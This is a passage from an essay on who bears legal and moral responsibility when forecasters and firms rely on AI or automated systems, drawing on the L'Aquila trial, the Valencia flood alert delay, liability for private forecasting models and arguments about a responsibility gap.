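Under that test, the National Hurricane Center's decision to rely heavily on an AI model is almost certainly protected. But the protection for discretion might fail if the center's manual required staff to confirm that the model had started from the right data and they skipped that check during a hurricane. Even then, the exclusion for wrong information could still defeat the claim. Clear written procedures for using AI would therefore make a forecasting agency slightly easier to sue, which gives agencies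 a reason not to write them.

### The L'Aquila trial

In some places, forecasters can face criminal charges even if they are immune from lawsuits. On 6 April 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila, after months of small tremors. Six days earlier, a government commission of experts had met there to discuss the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, wrongly told a television reporter that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy. Some residents who normally left their houses after a tremor stayed indoors on the night of the earthquake, and relatives blamed the reassurance.

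In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge was that they had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured the public. Many reports wrongly said that the court had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

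In the end, only the official who had told people not to worry was convicted. An AI forecast would not have protected him. If a model gives a 3% chance of disaster and an official tells the public there is no danger, the error is the official's, however the 3% was calculated.

### The late alert in Valencia

The floods of 29 October 2024 killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. Spain's weather agency had issued its highest warning for heavy rain soon after 7:30 that morning. The regional government did not send an emergency alert to people's phones until 8:11 in the evening, more than 12 hours later, when many of the victims were already dead or trapped.

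An investigating judge in the town of Catarroja examined whether the delay amounted to negligent homicide. In March 2025 she named as suspects Salomé Pradas, who had been the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso. Both had lost their posts after the floods. The judge declined requests to add the heads of the weather agency and the river authority, reasoning that the decision to alert the public belonged to the region. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, announced his resignation in November 2025.

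Pradas and her lawyers argued that she had not received vital information about one of the rivers in time. Such disputes would become more common if agencies relied on models that few officials understood. But Valencia already had a strong official warning, and even with a better model, officials would still have had to send the alert. Spanish law lets people claim compensation from a public body whose services failed, without proving that an official committed a crime. In principle, flood victims in Spain therefore have a better chance of compensation than the families in *Brown* did.

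### When the model belongs to a private company

The National Hurricane Center treats Google's model as guidance and issues the forecast under its own name. Google's Weather Lab website describes its hurricane forecasts as experimental and refers people to official services for warnings. NOAA built its own AI model from GraphCast, whose code Google released under a standard open licence. That licence supplies the software "as is" and excludes the developer's liability for damage as far as the law allows.

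Suppose Google's model puts a hurricane 100 miles too far east, the forecaster follows it, and a town gets no warning. The forecaster's choice is probably immune from lawsuits, and Google never promised the town anything. A resident could try to sue Google, but American courts have been unsympathetic to such claims. In *Brandt v. The Weather Channel* (1999), a family sued the channel after a man who had relied on its forecast died at sea. The judge found that the channel owed its viewers no duty to forecast correctly.

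The town's residents would have had no better claim if the forecaster had followed a government physics-based model, so AI has not created this gap in compensation. But it could make wrong forecasts harder to explain. NOAA can examine and rerun a model that it holds. If a company runs a secret model on its own computers and sends only the results, the agency may be unable to find out why a forecast was wrong. A public agency could reduce this risk by requiring the company, as a condition of use, to store each version of the model and its inputs for later investigation.

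American forecasters offer the public a substitute for liability by reporting on their own performance, and trading firms publish nothing comparable. The National Weather Service reviews its work after major disasters. The National Hurricane Center publishes its errors every year, including the figures showing that Google's model beat the center's own forecasters in 2025.

In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive may give flood victims a claim against a software company for injury and property damage. But the directive does not treat information as a product, so a court would have to decide whether a wrong forecast is a defect in the software or just incorrect information. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which could include some models that weather services use.

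Responsibility is least clear when a company issues its own public warnings. When the first of the two large earthquakes struck Turkey in February 2023, Google's Android system sent its most urgent alert to only 469 people. Google later told the BBC that about 10 million people had been close enough to receive one. The company published an account of the failure and changed its software. It had no legal duty to run the system, and Turkey had no national system that sent such warnings to everyone's phones. Because nobody was clearly obliged to warn those people, it is hard to say who should answer for the missing alerts.

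### Whether learning machines create a gap

Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does, because nobody can predict or control it. The trading cases undermine the inference that if nobody could predict the harm, nobody is responsible for it. Knight's staff did not predict what their router would do and could not explain it while it was happening, although it contained no machine learning. Regulators still had no trouble holding the firm responsible, and judged it on its limits, tests and alarms, which it did control. Matthias's argument is stronger for offences that depend on intent, where the law generally requires a person who foresaw the result.

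In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that the wrong person is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where the autopilot returned control to a surprised crew.

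Citigroup's regulators avoided this mistake. They fined the bank for having no hard block, even though a trader had typed the wrong number and overridden a warning. A false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 fits Elish's account better. A worker at the state's emergency management agency sent it to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to correct it. Federal investigators blamed poor safeguards and software as well as human error. The worker lost his job, though the head of the agency also resigned.

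Similarly, a hurricane forecaster who follows the most accurate AI model and is wrong could point to the model's record, while one who overrules it and is wrong would have no such excuse. If the public and managers judge the second error more harshly, forecasters will learn to defer to the model even when they have good reason to doubt it. They would still be formally responsible for the forecast, but would gradually stop using the judgement that justified giving them that responsibility. An agency can counter this by reviewing whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, as well as whether it turned out right.

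Hall's reply to Matthias, that choosing a complex program carries responsibility for its complexity, is persuasive for trading firms because they choose the program, profit from it and can do without it. It is less decisive for a weather service, because refusing to use a better model can also cost lives. An American court applied similar reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose at the time, but the court held the owners liable for not having them. Forecasters who had ignored the AI models before Hurricane Isaias would also have had to defend their decision, at least to the public.

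Even Hall's argument is hard to apply to harm that many firms cause together. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. Glah notes that many investors were using a strategy called portfolio insurance, which sold shares automatically as prices fell, and that each round of selling set off more. The programs worked as their owners intended, and no single owner could have stopped the crash by behaving better. A regulator looking for a firm with weak controls to punish might find none. Learned models that react alike could produce the same result, and their owners might not know they were alike. In such a case, regulators could require trading firms to pay into a fund for investors who sold at absurd prices. Matthias says society already handles some accidents this way, by sharing the cost without deciding whose fault it was.
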